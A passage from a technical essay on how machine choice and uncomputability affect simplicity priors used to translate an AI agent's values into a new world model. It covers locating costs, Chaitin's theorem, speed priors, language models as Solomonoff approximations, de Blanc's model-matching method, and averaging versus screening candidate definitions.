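| 5 | 0.24 or 0.30 | 0.07 or 0.18 | 0.18 or 0.02 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 |

The published results for length 5 give two different values for each pair. Most of these correlations are very weak, and Turing machines and cellular automata show practically none for the longer strings.

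The raw counts help explain the low correlations. Among the four-bit strings from cellular automata, 1111 and 0000 account for 69% of the total. The other fourteen range from 3.3% down to 1.6%, a difference of about one bit between the most and least common. The low correlations show that a ranking is fragile when the gaps are a fraction of a bit, but they don't prove that the machines truly disagree, because sampling noise alone could reorder strings this close together.

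Rankings from machines of the same kind agree much better. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) compares rankings from four-state and five-state Turing machines and finds a Spearman correlation of 0.93, though 20 strings moved by 600 places or more. This comparison is little evidence about the effect of changing from one kind of machine to another. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) had described that effect as an open question.

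*Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution* (Zenil, Badillo and colleagues, 2017) makes the broadest comparison, covering several levels of computing power. The weakest machines were finite-state transducers, which read an input once and have no memory beyond their current state. Next came 40,000 context-free grammars, which are sets of rewriting rules like those linguists use for sentences. The strongest were Turing machines, which Zenil and colleagues also stopped early, after 27, 54 or 81 steps, to imitate intermediate levels of power. All the rankings correlated with one another, and those from more powerful machines agreed more closely with the ranking from the full set of Turing machines. Zenil and colleagues conclude that very different models produce similar distributions, so arbitrary choices may matter less than one would fear.

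Two features of the design make the agreement look stronger than it is. Zenil and colleagues gave every string the same score as its reversal and as the string with its 0s and 1s swapped, so all the rankings share these symmetries. The time-limited machines correlate perfectly with the four-state Turing machines when the limit reaches 107 steps, but only because they are the same machines and every one that ever halts does so within 107 steps.

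Distributions that rank strings in the same order can also differ in how much more probable they make one string than another. In one of the published distributions for transducers, 00 is 12.7 times as probable as 01, a gap of 3.7 bits. Among the grammars, 00 is only 1.9 times as frequent, a gap of just under one bit. If an agent used these distributions as priors, its odds of 00 over 01 would equal these ratios.

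Some pairs of strings even reverse order between experiments. Zenil and Delahaye's cellular automata produced 0010 about one and a half times as often as 0001, whereas 4% more of the grammars generated 0001 than 0010. The two experiments counted strings differently, so this is weak evidence about any particular pair, but one would expect such reversals when gaps are small.

None of these experiments measured a locating cost. The strings were at most 12 bits long in the largest comparison, and no machine received a world model as input. The experiments also average over many small machines, whereas an agent with a locating-cost prior uses one universal machine. They support the view that machines rank strings the same way in extreme cases, such as a row of 0s against an irregular string. But they give no reason to expect the same ranking on every machine for bridges that are only a few bits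 apart.

### A million numbered rooms

Even the way a machine encodes numbers can greatly change the weights. Suppose a million identical people are in white rooms with doors numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. The programs for their experiences share the part that creates the building and differ only in the room number at the end. The machine reads three symbols, 0, 1 and an end marker, each with probability 1/3. Room 1 needs one digit and room 10 needs four, since ten in binary is 1010. Someone who doesn't know their room number should therefore consider room 1 to be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as probable as room 10, and more than a billion times as probable as room 1,000,000.

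The odds depend on the code used to write the number. The last two rows of the table use codes from Bédard (2025), *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*.

| How the machine writes the room number | Odds of room 1 against room 10 |
|---|---|
| 20 binary digits for every room | 1 to 1 |
| Decimal digits and an end marker, all equally probable | 11 to 1 |
| Binary digits and an end marker, all equally probable | 27 to 1 |
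| Binary, with a row of 0s in front to give the length | 64 to 1 |
| A row of 0s as long as the room number, then a 1 | 512 to 1 |

The people are identical, and only the notation differs between the rows. Relying on these odds can also lose you money. Suppose an experimenter wakes you once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking, and each time offers a bet that wins $20 in room 1 and loses $50 in room 2. With the three-symbol machine, room 2 needs one more digit than room 1, so you are 75% confident of being in room 1. You therefore expect to win $2.50 on average from each bet, so you accept both and lose $30 overall. With 20 digits for every room, you would refuse.

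A universal machine can limit this effect because a program can switch to another way of writing numbers. The Sun's number takes 149 bits in the code that puts a row of 0s in front, but only 87 in another of Bédard's codes, which writes the length itself in binary. If the instructions for switching codes take fewer than 62 bits, the shortest program will use the 87-bit code, whichever one is built in. But the odds in the table correspond to gaps of nine bits or less, and hardly any switching instructions are that short. The built-in notation is therefore most likely to determine the result when the gap is small.

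### Whether a program splits into a world and a location

The numbered rooms and Hutter's address both depend on a program having one part that generates a world and another that finds something in it. The shortest program that produces someone's observations might not have these parts. It might not generate a world at all, or it might use the same bits to generate a world and to find the observer in it, so that no one could separate the two parts and measure each.

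The usual argument for the split is that it saves bits. Thirty years of sensory data came to about 10^16 bits in the earlier estimate. A theory of physics takes 160,000 bits and a coordinate takes 329, and their total is negligible beside that, even with generous allowances for initial conditions, random events and code that reads the data off the particles. This is a good argument against a program that lists the observations, but it doesn't exclude every other program, and nobody can check them all.

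For a program that has to output both the world model w and the bridge b, there is a theorem. Let w* be the shortest program for w. Tromp exhibits a program which proves that

K(w, b) ≤ K(w) + K(b | w*) + 657.

The shortest joint description of the world and the bridge is at most 657 bits longer than K(w) + K(b | w*). In the other direction, K(b | w*) is at most K(w, b) − K(w) plus a fixed number of bits. The proof of this second inequality simulates infinitely many programs in parallel, and Tromp gives no figure for its constant. Interleaving the world and the bridge can therefore save only a fixed number of bits, but the one explicit constant is already about six times the length of Hutter's address for a person. The theorem also does not cover programs that output only the observations, which are the ones an observer uses for prediction.

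Reusing a program's own bits can greatly shorten the description of a particular place. For example, a program that generates the universe could then read the first 329 bits of its own text as a coordinate. This would pick out one cubic metre at one second with an instruction of perhaps a few dozen bits, instead of a 329-bit address. Writing the same physics in another language produces a different text, so the shortcut leads to a different place. A change of machine could therefore change the description length of that cubic metre by some 300 bits, even if nobody designed either machine to favour it. There are so few short programs that only a tiny fraction of places have such shortcuts, and it would take extraordinary luck for a diamond or an observer to be in one of them.

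The discount also depends on what the bridge receives as input. A bridge that reads the program's text can reuse its bits directly, but Hutter's observer program reads only the history that the program generates. If that history is finite, the bridge can still recover a shortest program for it by trying all programs of the right length until one produces it. This requires instructions for the search and the program's length, which takes about 18 bits to specify for a program of 160,000 bits.

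An agent that already has a separate world model w can count the bits each value bridge needs to locate things, given w, without settling any of this. It can do so whether or not a cleverer program could have merged the bridge with w. An agent like AIXI may have no identifiable model of the room in its webcam predictor. It can't calculate K(b | w) until someone specifies w, and extracting a world model from the predictor would itself require a bridge rule.

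## What can be computed about the cost of finding something

No algorithm can calculate the locating cost K(b | w) for every bridge rule b, even given the world model w. A computer can find upper bounds on the cost that improve the longer it searches, but it has no general way to find matching lower bounds.

### Searching for a short program

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the standard search. The computer runs the first program for one step, then the first two for another step each, then the first three, and so on. This way, a program that runs forever doesn't hold up the others, and every program that stops eventually gets the steps it needs. Whenever a program outputs b and stops, the computer records its length if it is the shortest so far. This record can only fall, and it reaches K(b | w) after finitely many steps.

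There is no general way to check whether the record has reached its final value. Suppose the record is 50 bits and some shorter programs are still running. One of them might output b a trillion steps from now. Ruling this out in general would require knowing which programs eventually stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

The ranking of two bridges can therefore change several times during a search. The table gives an invented example with the vault bridge and the camera bridge, whose true costs are again 30 and 50 bits. The search starts from programs the designers wrote by hand and looks for shorter ones.

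| Search time | Shortest vault program | Shortest camera program | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 410 bits | 380 bits | Camera, by 30 bits |
| One hour | 95 bits | 140 bits | Vault, by 45 bits |
| One day | 71 bits | 50 bits | Camera, by 21 bits |
| One year | 30 bits | 50 bits | Vault, by 20 bits |

A locating-cost prior based on these lengths favours the camera by two million to one after one day, and the vault by a million to one after a year. Both bounds improved between the first hour and the first day, but the ranking went from right to wrong, because either bound can fall further than the other.

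### No procedure ranks every pair

No single procedure can correctly rank every pair of bridges by cost, even though people can often compare two things, such as heights, without measuring either. For a single pair, a program that gives the right answer trivially exists, since it is either the one that prints "vault" or the one that prints "camera".

The proof adapts a standard argument based on Berry's paradox. The phrase "the smallest whole number that no English phrase of under 200 characters can define" is itself under 200 characters, yet it defines that number. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) uses this paradox to prove that K is uncomputable. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) uses it to show that no algorithm can compute even a lower bound on K, unless that bound never rises above some fixed number.

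For rankings, suppose a world has 20,000 objects and each bridge rule is a string of 20,000 bits, with a 1 for every object it counts as valuable. Suppose also that a procedure R can compute which of any two such strings has the higher locating cost. We can then find the string with the highest cost, z, by running a knockout tournament among all the strings. There are fewer than 2^20,000 programs shorter than 20,000 bits, so at least one string has no program that short. The cost of z is therefore at least 20,000 bits.

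But "run the tournament with R and output the winner" is a description of z. If R and the instructions for the tournament take 10,000 bits, and the number 20,000 takes another 30, then z can be described in at most 10,030 bits. This is a contradiction, so R doesn't exist. (The tournament would take extremely long, but running time doesn't affect computability.) In general, a procedure that ranks all such bridges in a world of n objects must be nearly n bits long, so no finite procedure works for worlds of every size.

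Comparing costs remains uncomputable even if only large gaps matter. Suppose that R has to be right only when two costs differ by more than 1,000 bits, and may give either answer otherwise. Let R compare every pair of strings, counting a win for the string it ranks as costlier, and let x be the string with the most wins. Then x either beat z or beat some string that beat z. Otherwise z would have beaten x and everything that x beat, which would give z more wins. Each comparison can be wrong by at most 1,000 bits, so x costs at most 2,000 bits less than z, and therefore at least 18,000 bits. But x also has a description of about 10,030 bits, which is a contradiction. No general procedure can therefore pick out even the pairs whose gap is wide enough to survive a change of machine.

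These proofs concern procedures that must handle every bridge, including random lists of valuable objects. A designer who compares a few short rules may do better, but needs a way to establish lower bounds.

### Proving that a bridge is expensive

To prove that one bridge has a shorter description than another, a designer would normally give a short program for the first and prove that the second has no program as short. Gregory Chaitin, a founder of algorithmic information theory, showed that for any sound formal theory there is a number k₀ such that the theory can't prove of any particular string that its description length exceeds k₀, even though this is true of all but finitely many strings.

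The proof is another version of Berry's paradox. A program can list the theorems of the theory until it finds one of the form "K(x) > k₀" for a particular x, and then output x. The program needs to contain only the theory's axioms and rules, the number k₀ and a few instructions. If k₀ is larger than the program's length in bits, the program describes x in fewer than k₀ bits, so the theorem is false. A sound theory proves no false theorems, so the search never succeeds for such a k₀. The same argument covers locating costs, because the program can receive w as input.

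The limit is roughly the description length of the theory. Bédard supposes, for illustration, that ZFC, the usual set of axioms for mathematics, can be described in 5,000 bits. Most 6,000-bit strings then need more than 5,000 bits to describe, but ZFC can't prove this for any of them. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives a rough upper estimate of 100,000 bits for the limit under most natural choices of theory and machine.

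If every program has at least one bit, a proof that one bridge requires at least k₀ bits more than another would also prove that the first requires more than k₀ bits. So no theory can prove a gap as large as its limit, k₀. Smaller gaps may be provable. The threshold of 1,658 bits in the BLC8 and Brainfuck example is below 5,000, so Chaitin's theorem wouldn't rule out a proof that a gap exceeds that threshold.

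The work involved is a more immediate obstacle. The direct way to prove that the camera bridge needs a program longer than 30 bits is to check all of the roughly two billion programs of up to 30 bits. A computer can run them all, but for each one that hasn't stopped, somebody must prove that it will never output the bridge. For a bound of 329 bits, the length of a coordinate accurate to a metre and a second, there are about 10^99 programs to check. A quicker proof may exist in a particular case, but there is no general method for finding one.

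Randomness can provide lower bounds on description length that proof cannot. According to *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, at least a fraction 1 − 2^(−c) of all n-bit strings have a description length of n − c or more. If I toss a coin 10,000 times, I can therefore be more than 99.9% sure that the result has a description length of at least 9,990 bits. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) points out that an algorithm can calculate a suitable limit for a given theory but can't then calculate a string whose complexity exceeds it, though coin tosses almost always produce one. This only helps with bridge rules chosen by tossing coins, and nobody chooses a definition of diamond that way.

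### Degrees of uncomputability

Some uncomputable quantities are harder to approximate than others. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) classified several versions of the universal prior by how well an algorithm can approximate them. A quantity is computable if an algorithm can calculate it to any desired accuracy and then stop. It is lower semicomputable if an algorithm can produce lower bounds that rise towards it, and upper semicomputable if an algorithm can produce upper bounds that fall towards it. It is limit-computable if an algorithm can produce guesses that converge to it, even if they sometimes overshoot and reverse direction.

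| Quantity | Class | What a longer calculation gives |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a bridge in a fixed code | Computable | The exact value |
| Locating cost | Upper semicomputable | Falling upper bounds |
| Universal prior M(x) | Lower semicomputable | Rising lower bounds |
| M's probability for the next bit | Limit-computable | Guesses that can rise or fall |
| Cost gap between two bridges | Limit-computable | Guesses that can rise or fall |
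| M without the programs that stop printing | Not limit-computable on some machines | No guesses guaranteed to settle |

An algorithm can approach M(x) from below by running all programs and adding 2^(−n) each time an n-bit program prints x. Predicting the next bit requires dividing one such sum by another. Both sums keep growing, so their ratio can move either way, as can the difference between two falling estimates of locating costs.

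Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no algorithm can do better by approximating M's predictions from below. If one could, an algorithm could write 1s until M's probability for another 1 had provably passed one half, then write a 0, and repeat this for ever. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet M would give every 0 in it a probability below one half. This is impossible, because on any computable sequence M's probability for the correct next symbol approaches 1.

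The last row of the table leaves out programs that print x and then stop printing. A program belongs in the sum only if it keeps printing bits forever, and running it for any finite time can't establish that. Leike and Hutter built a universal machine on which the remaining sum isn't even limit-computable.

They argue that a model of ideal reasoning must be at least limit-computable, since otherwise no ordinary computer could approximate it. The locating-cost prior meets this condition, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI does not. One reason is that two actions may have the same value, and no finite calculation can distinguish an exact tie from a very small difference. An agent avoids this problem if it accepts any action whose value is within a small ε of the best. Leike and Hutter show that, with a suitable definition of value, such an agent is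 limit-computable.

Locating costs are whole numbers of bits, so each record can fall only finitely many times, and the ranking eventually settles even if the two costs are exactly equal. If an agent instead adds up the weights of all the programs for each bridge, as the universal prior does, and the two sums are equal, the running totals could keep overtaking each other for ever.

### The ideal as a gold standard

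Solomonoff knew that his prior was uncomputable and didn't consider this a fatal objection. In a 1997 paper, which Neth quotes, he wrote that the prior could still serve as a "gold standard" for systems that learn from experience. An actual system would stop the search after some fixed time and use the shortest programs found so far. More time brings it closer to the ideal, so designers at least know what they are aiming for. Sterkenburg compares this to philosophical work on ideal rationality, which describes norms that no real person could fully meet but people could try to approximate.

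Sterkenburg thinks the standard gives much less guidance than it seems to. A reasoner who has to act must decide when to stop calculating. If the reasoner uses a computable rule to decide, the resulting method is itself computable and can no longer learn every computable pattern. Without such a rule, the method isn't really available to the reasoner. The advice to approximate the ideal also doesn't exclude any computable prediction method, because for each one it is possible to design a universal machine on which only that method runs within the time limit. The method then counts as an approximation to some universal prior.

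Part of this criticism is the machine problem again, and a designer who has already chosen a machine can reply that most methods approximate that machine's prior badly. But the designer still can't tell from the ideal which approximations are good after a limited time. In the invented search for the vault and camera programs, a designer would have had the right ranking after an hour but the wrong one by the end of the day.

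### Neth's dilemma

Approximation is one answer to the uncomputability objection. The usual answer to machine dependence is that universal priors merge as data arrive. Neth argues that one cannot give both answers, because approximations of universal priors aren't guaranteed to merge.

The argument uses a proof, published by the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963, that no computable method of prediction can detect every computable pattern. Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, quotes Carnap's view that no machine could invent scientific theories, but that a mechanical procedure could in many cases calculate how far given observations confirm a given hypothesis.

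Any computable prior p assigns probability zero to some computable infinite sequence D. The first bit of D is 0, and each later bit is the one p makes less probable given the bits before it, or 0 if both are equally probable. D is computable because p is. Each bit after the first has a probability of at most one half under p, given the bits before it, so p assigns the first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−(n−1)), which approaches zero as n grows.

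Suppose p always assigns a 90% probability to the last bit repeating. Its diagonal sequence is 010101…, about the simplest pattern apart from a constant one, and p keeps assigning 90% to the wrong bit forever. Mixing in the hypothesis that the bits alternate fixes this, but the new prior has its own diagonal sequence. The exact universal prior avoids this problem only because no algorithm can compute its predictions and then write the opposite.

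*On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) states a stronger result about estimable priors, which are those whose probabilities an algorithm can calculate to within any chosen error. No estimable prior dominates all the computable probability distributions, even if its probabilities are allowed to add up to less than 1. The failure therefore doesn't depend on requiring the approximation to obey all the laws of probability.

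Neth considers two computable approximations, p and p′. Each gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence, but p′ may give positive probability to p's diagonal sequence. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then no longer applies, because it requires both priors to give probability zero to the same events. The two approximations may come from different machines, or from one machine with different ways of cutting the search short.

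They may even polarise, which means that the same evidence drives them towards complete disagreement. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if p gives positive probability to some event that p′ rules out, then p gives positive probability to becoming polarised from p′. For example, suppose one reasoner is certain that the data are fair coin tosses, while another gives that a 50% chance and an endless row of 0s the other 50%. After ten 0s, the second reasoner is 99.9% sure that every later bit will be 0, while the first still gives this a probability of zero. The gap widens with each further 0, and the second reasoner gave an endless row of 0s, and therefore polarisation, a 50% chance from the start.

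So a defender who replaces the uncomputable priors with computable approximations loses the guarantee of merging. Accepting only approximations that rule out the same events would restore the guarantee. But every computable prior rules out some computable sequence, so the accepted approximations would share a substantive assumption about the world, which a universal prior was supposed to avoid.

Neth also considers the objection that an agent's real prior is the exact one, and that the approximation is only a tool for working out what the agent believes. Neth replies that a physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is unclear what would make the exact prior the agent's own. This seems right for AI systems, whose behaviour depends on calculations they actually perform.

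Neth concludes only that merging "is not guaranteed". He treats the approximation method as a black box and doesn't show that two sensible approximations ever diverge on realistic data. A prior that admits nothing but fair coin tosses is a very poor approximation to Solomonoff's, and better ones are much better protected against divergence. Suppose two computable priors both give positive weight to every program that prints each new bit within a certain time limit. If such a program generates the data, both priors' predictions converge on the actual sequence, and therefore on each other. No program within the limit can print the priors' diagonal sequences, so an adversary would need more computing power than the limit allows. Processes that slow may exist in nature, but Neth gives no example of one that would keep two reasonable approximations from agreeing.

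The dilemma matters for observation bridges that make different predictions. It does not affect value bridges that make the same predictions, because the merging theorem never applied to them.

### Time limits and fixed codes

The most direct substitute for K is the length of the shortest program that outputs the bridge within a fixed number of steps. A computer can calculate this exactly by running every short enough program up to the limit. In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, Vitányi (2020) surveyed recent proposals for computing or approximating K and found some viable and others problematic. One proposal is the Coding Theorem Method, which the earlier experiments with small Turing machines used.

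Exhaustive search soon becomes impossible as programs get longer. There are about two billion programs of up to 30 bits, and a computer that performs 10^15 steps a second could run each for a million steps in two seconds total. There are about 5 × 10^33 programs of up to 111 bits, the length of Hutter's address for a person, and running each for a million steps would take the same computer about 10^17 years. At that length, designers have to rely on programs that a person or a clever search happens to find, so the score depends partly on who looked and for how long.

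A second option is to give up universal machines. Minimum description length is a statistical method that selects the hypothesis that gives the shortest description of itself and the data together in some chosen code. The code can be simple enough for a computer to calculate every length. Suppose a code for definitions has 16 symbols of four bits each, including "6", "protons", "neutrons" and "and". "6 protons" then takes 8 bits and "6 protons and 6 neutrons" takes 20. The broad definition of carbon is 12 bits shorter, so it is favored by 4,096 to 1.

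This calculation is exact, but it strengthens the machine-dependence objection. A second code with a symbol for carbon-12 would reverse the ranking. Fixed codes also needn't be able to simulate one another, so there may be no constant that limits how far their lengths differ. To value every prime-numbered room up to a million, a code that can only list rooms needs 78,498 entries, while a code with a symbol for "prime" needs a few dozen bits. The difference grows without limit as the building gets larger. Sterkenburg adds that every code corresponds to a probability distribution and every computable predictor to a code, so "prefer what is simple" gives no guidance until someone has chosen the code.

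### Charging for running time

A speed prior reduces the weight of programs that take a long time to run. Schmidhuber proposed a prior of this kind in 2002. The simplest version of the idea, due to Levin, gives each program the cost

length + log₂(number of steps),

so that doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit. Unlike K, the lowest total cost is computable, because the search has a natural end. Suppose the computer has found a program with a total cost of 50. It can ignore every program of 50 bits or more, and it can stop a 30-bit program after 2^20 steps, since any longer run would bring its cost above 50. All the remaining tests together take about 5.5 × 10^16 steps, or about a minute on the same computer.

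The charge has a large effect on bridges that search for things. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A bridge that examines all of them, at one step each, is charged log₂(10^80), or about 266 bits, if this scan dominates its running time. The table compares it with a bridge that specifies a single atom by number. That number also takes 266 bits, and the instructions for fetching the atom take another 20.

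| Bridge | Length | Steps | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine every atom for a match | 40 bits | 10^80 | 306 bits |
| Fetch an atom by number, with direct access | 286 bits | 1,000 | 296 bits |
| Fetch an atom by number, walking past the others | 286 bits | up to 10^80 | up to 552 bits |

The search is 246 bits shorter than the numbered address. With a penalty for running time, the address comes out ahead by 10 bits if the machine can jump straight to an atom. A speed prior therefore removes most of the advantage that a short description such as "carbon bound to four other carbon atoms" has over an arbitrary address. If the machine must pass all the other atoms to reach a distant one, the search comes out ahead again.

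The result depends on more than the machine's instruction set. Some machines take roughly the square of the time that others take for the same job. Squaring the running time doubles its logarithm, so the charge for the scan would rise from 266 bits to 532. An interpreter no longer adds a constant to every charge, because this change of machine raises the charge more for slow programs than for fast ones.

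The penalty for running time also depends on the form of the world model. If the agent already has a complete record of the atoms, the scan may well be the longest part of the calculation. If the model is a program that the bridge must first run for 10^100 steps, that run adds 332 bits to every bridge's penalty. The scan adds almost nothing more, so the search regains its advantage over the address. Anyone who wants to penalise slow bridges must decide whether to count the time needed to generate the world.

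### Neural networks as approximations

Large neural networks predict text and other data well, and some researchers regard them as practical approximations to Solomonoff's ideal. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that training a language model approximates the universal prior and that predicting the next word approximates Solomonoff's method of prediction. They construct a program that contains the model and a compressed copy of a text, from which it reproduces the original. Arithmetic coding compresses the text to about n bits if the model gave it a probability of 2^(−n), so better predictions make the program shorter.

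This shows that a language model provides upper bounds on description length, but not that the bounds are close. Wan and Mei add up the weights of their programs and observe that the total can't exceed the universal prior, but they don't limit how far below it the total may be. They also build the trained model into the universal machine, so its size doesn't count. Otherwise, a model with a billion 16-bit parameters would add 16 billion bits to every program. The resulting lengths are correct for a machine with that model built in, but such a machine is learned from data and has the limits of all learned machines.

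Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reject the comparison in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They report that a later version of Wan and Mei's argument explicitly assumes that the constructed prior is already close to Solomonoff's. They also tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on streams of digits from a class of 177,591 programs.

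The test compared language models with a simple predictor that uses only how often each digit has appeared. A mixture that gives this predictor a starting weight of 10% can never have a total loss more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, above the predictor's. After 24 digits, the best language model's total loss was 4.5 bits above the predictor's, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 digits, the gap levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for the three closest models but kept growing for others.

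These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models in general predict as a universal mixture does. A mixture that gave the simple predictor a tiny weight may do much worse than that predictor at first, but it can't keep falling further behind forever. But the evidence covers only streams of at most 256 digits and fairly small models. Zenil and colleagues consider systems like Fable and Astra better candidates for this kind of induction, because they also build and test explicit models such as programs.

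Other work supports a weaker claim, that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns of some kind. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 experiment by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who chose a network's parameters at random and recorded which function it computed. Functions with short descriptions came up far more often, roughly as 2^(−length) would predict. They measured length with Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens data by exploiting repeated stretches. This measure is very different from K, since it gives almost no compression for the binary digits of π, which a short program can generate. Sterkenburg regards the experiment as a useful finding about one particular bias, but sees no reason to treat that bias as a substitute for the universal prior.

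*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) notes that Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't automatically apply to transformers, the networks behind most language models, and that there is no general equivalence between transformers and Solomonoff induction. Putnam's argument applies to a language model as it does to any other computable predictor, so there is always some computable sequence that the model fails to predict.

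A language model can nevertheless score bridge rules by computing the probability of each rule's text given a description of the world model. The calculation takes seconds and always ends, and it might favor the broad definition of carbon over the narrow one by four bits. But the model scores the text rather than the rule it expresses, so stating the same definition in German or in clumsier English could easily change the score by more than four bits.

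## Whether an approximate prior can guide the translation of values

How accurate an approximate prior has to be depends on what the agent uses it for. If rewording a definition changes its score by four bits, the agent can't use the score to choose between two definitions that are four bits apart, but the score may still be good enough to reject a definition that is a thousand bits longer.

An agent that has just replaced its world model needs a utility function for the new model before it can plan. Neth's dilemma concerns whether predictions converge, but convergence would not give the agent a utility function, because the candidate value bridges may all predict the same data. The agent needs a ranking of those bridges that is already correct when it acts.

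The prior can't supply candidate bridges by itself. "Everything counts as diamond" is one of the shortest value bridges, so an agent that weighted every possible bridge by its length would prefer it to any definition from chemistry. Some other method must first find bridges that fit the old concept, and the prior can then choose among them.

### Matching two models by their behaviour

De Blanc's 2011 method can supply candidate translations, since it searches for a pair of maps that let the old and new models simulate each other. Each model consists of one probability table per action, which gives the action's effect on the state of the world, and one table for the sensor readings.

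Let T₀ˣ be the old model's table for action x and T₁ˣ the new model's. One can predict the effect of x in the new model by translating the current state into the old model with the map φ, applying T₀ˣ, and translating the result back with a second map. De Blanc writes the second map as φ⁻¹, although it needn't be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps makes φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ close to T₁ˣ for every action, and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ close to T₀ˣ. The search minimises the total misfit, including that in the sensor readings.

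In the corridor example, where a corridor of four cells turns out to have five, de Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends, and the old second cell comes back as itself with 85% probability. The claim is too strong for the new middle cell, which comes back as itself with only 28% probability and as each of its neighbours with about 36%.

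The method requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models and not on the names of their states. This is reasonable, since names carry no information about the world, but it creates exact ties. Suppose the old model has the states "diamond in the vault" and "picture in front of the camera", and exchanging the two would leave all its tables unchanged. Exchanging them in φ and φ⁻¹ then leaves the total misfit unchanged. One version of φ gives the old utility of a diamond to real diamonds, and the other gives it to pictures. The old utility function distinguishes the two states, but the search for φ does not use it.

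Readers raised other doubts in a forum discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One thought it was premature to look for a specific algorithm, because choosing a new ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why the method measures misfit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the direction of the comparison. For example, the divergence of a coin with a 90% chance of heads from a fair coin is 0.53 bits, while that of the fair coin from the biased one is 0.74 bits. A different measure might favour a different φ, so choosing a measure raises much the same problem as choosing a reference machine. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models.

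*Natural Latents* (2025) addresses the more general question of when a translation is possible. It considers two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities in a model that are not observed directly. The paper gives simple conditions that guarantee one agent's latent variables can be translated into the other's, and its theorems allow for small violations of these conditions. Designers could use such a result to check whether a concept can be translated into a new model before they attach values to it. But if both definitions of carbon pass this check, the agent still has to choose between them.

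### Choosing, averaging and screening

An agent can use the locating-cost prior to pick the lowest-cost bridge and ignore the others. It can also keep all the bridges and average the utilities they assign, weighting each bridge by 2^(−cost). More modestly, it can screen out bridges that cost far more than the lowest-cost one and choose among the rest by some other method.

Suppose three definitions of diamond fit the agent's old concept equally well. The broad definition includes carbon-14 and the narrow one doesn't. The dated definition agrees with the broad one until a particular hour in the next 120 years, then counts graphite instead. Those 120 years contain about a million hours, so specifying one takes 20 bits, and on machine U the instruction to switch to graphite takes another 10. The table gives invented lengths in bits for the three definitions on two machines, and their shares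 of the total weight.

| Definition | Cost on U | Weight on U | Cost on V | Weight on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 60 bits | 94% | 66 bits | 11% |
| Narrow | 64 bits | 6% | 63 bits | 89% |
| Dated | 90 bits | 1 in 1.1 billion | 88 bits | 1 in 38 million |

No bit count changes by more than six between the machines, but the broad and narrow definitions swap places in the ranking. An agent that takes the bridge that needs the fewest bits uses the broad definition on U and the narrow one on V. If it can make either 100 kilograms of carbon-14 diamond or a smaller amount of ordinary diamond, however small, it makes the carbon-14 diamond on U and the ordinary diamond on V.

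Averaging over bridges makes the two machines disagree less often. The carbon-14 diamond is then worth 94 kilograms of ordinary diamond on U and 11 kilograms on V, so the agent's choice depends on the machine only if it could make between 11 and 94 kilograms of ordinary diamond. If it could make 96 kilograms, it would do so on both machines. An agent on U that used only the highest-weighted bridge would give up those 96 kilograms for carbon-14 diamond that its designers may not want.

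If the agent discards every definition that takes over 20 bits more to specify than the simplest one, it keeps the broad and narrow definitions and discards the dated one on both machines. It then needs a rule for acting on the two that remain, such as choosing the option with the best worst case. Fifty kilograms of ordinary diamond are worth 50 under both definitions, while the carbon-14 diamond is worth 100 under one and nothing under the other, so the agent would choose the ordinary diamond under this rule. However, the designers have to choose the cut-off, and a cut-off of 27 bits would keep the dated definition on V but not on U. Keeping one more definition can change the decision, because an option's worst case may be its value under that definition.

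Screening also deals better than averaging with large families of similar bridges, because it removes every member of the family, while averaging includes them all. For example, there is a dated definition for each of the million hours. If these all have the same weight on a given machine, their combined weight is about a thousandth of the broad definition's on U. On V it is a thirty-second of the narrow definition's, which gives the family nearly 3% of the total weight.

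### A negligible weight and an enormous utility

The dated definition's tiny weight limits its influence on an average only if its utilities are not much larger than the others'. Suppose it assigns up to 2^40 units of value, about a trillion, to the graphite the agent could make after the switch, while the broad and narrow definitions never assign more than 100 to any option. With the weights in the table, the graphite's average value is about 960 on U and 29,000 on V. The agent would plan to make graphite whichever machine is used, even though the dated definition has almost no weight on either.

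A change of units can produce numbers this large. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, or roughly 2^85. If utility counts atoms of carbon under one definition and kilograms under another, the first has an advantage of 85 bits in the average, far more than the 30 bits that separate the dated definition from the broad one on U. If utilities have no limit, the average may not exist. A few extra bits can turn 2^40 into 2^(2^40), so as bridges get longer, their utilities can grow faster than their weights shrink. Screening and taking the shortest bridge both avoid this problem because they compare the lengths of bridges and ignore utilities.

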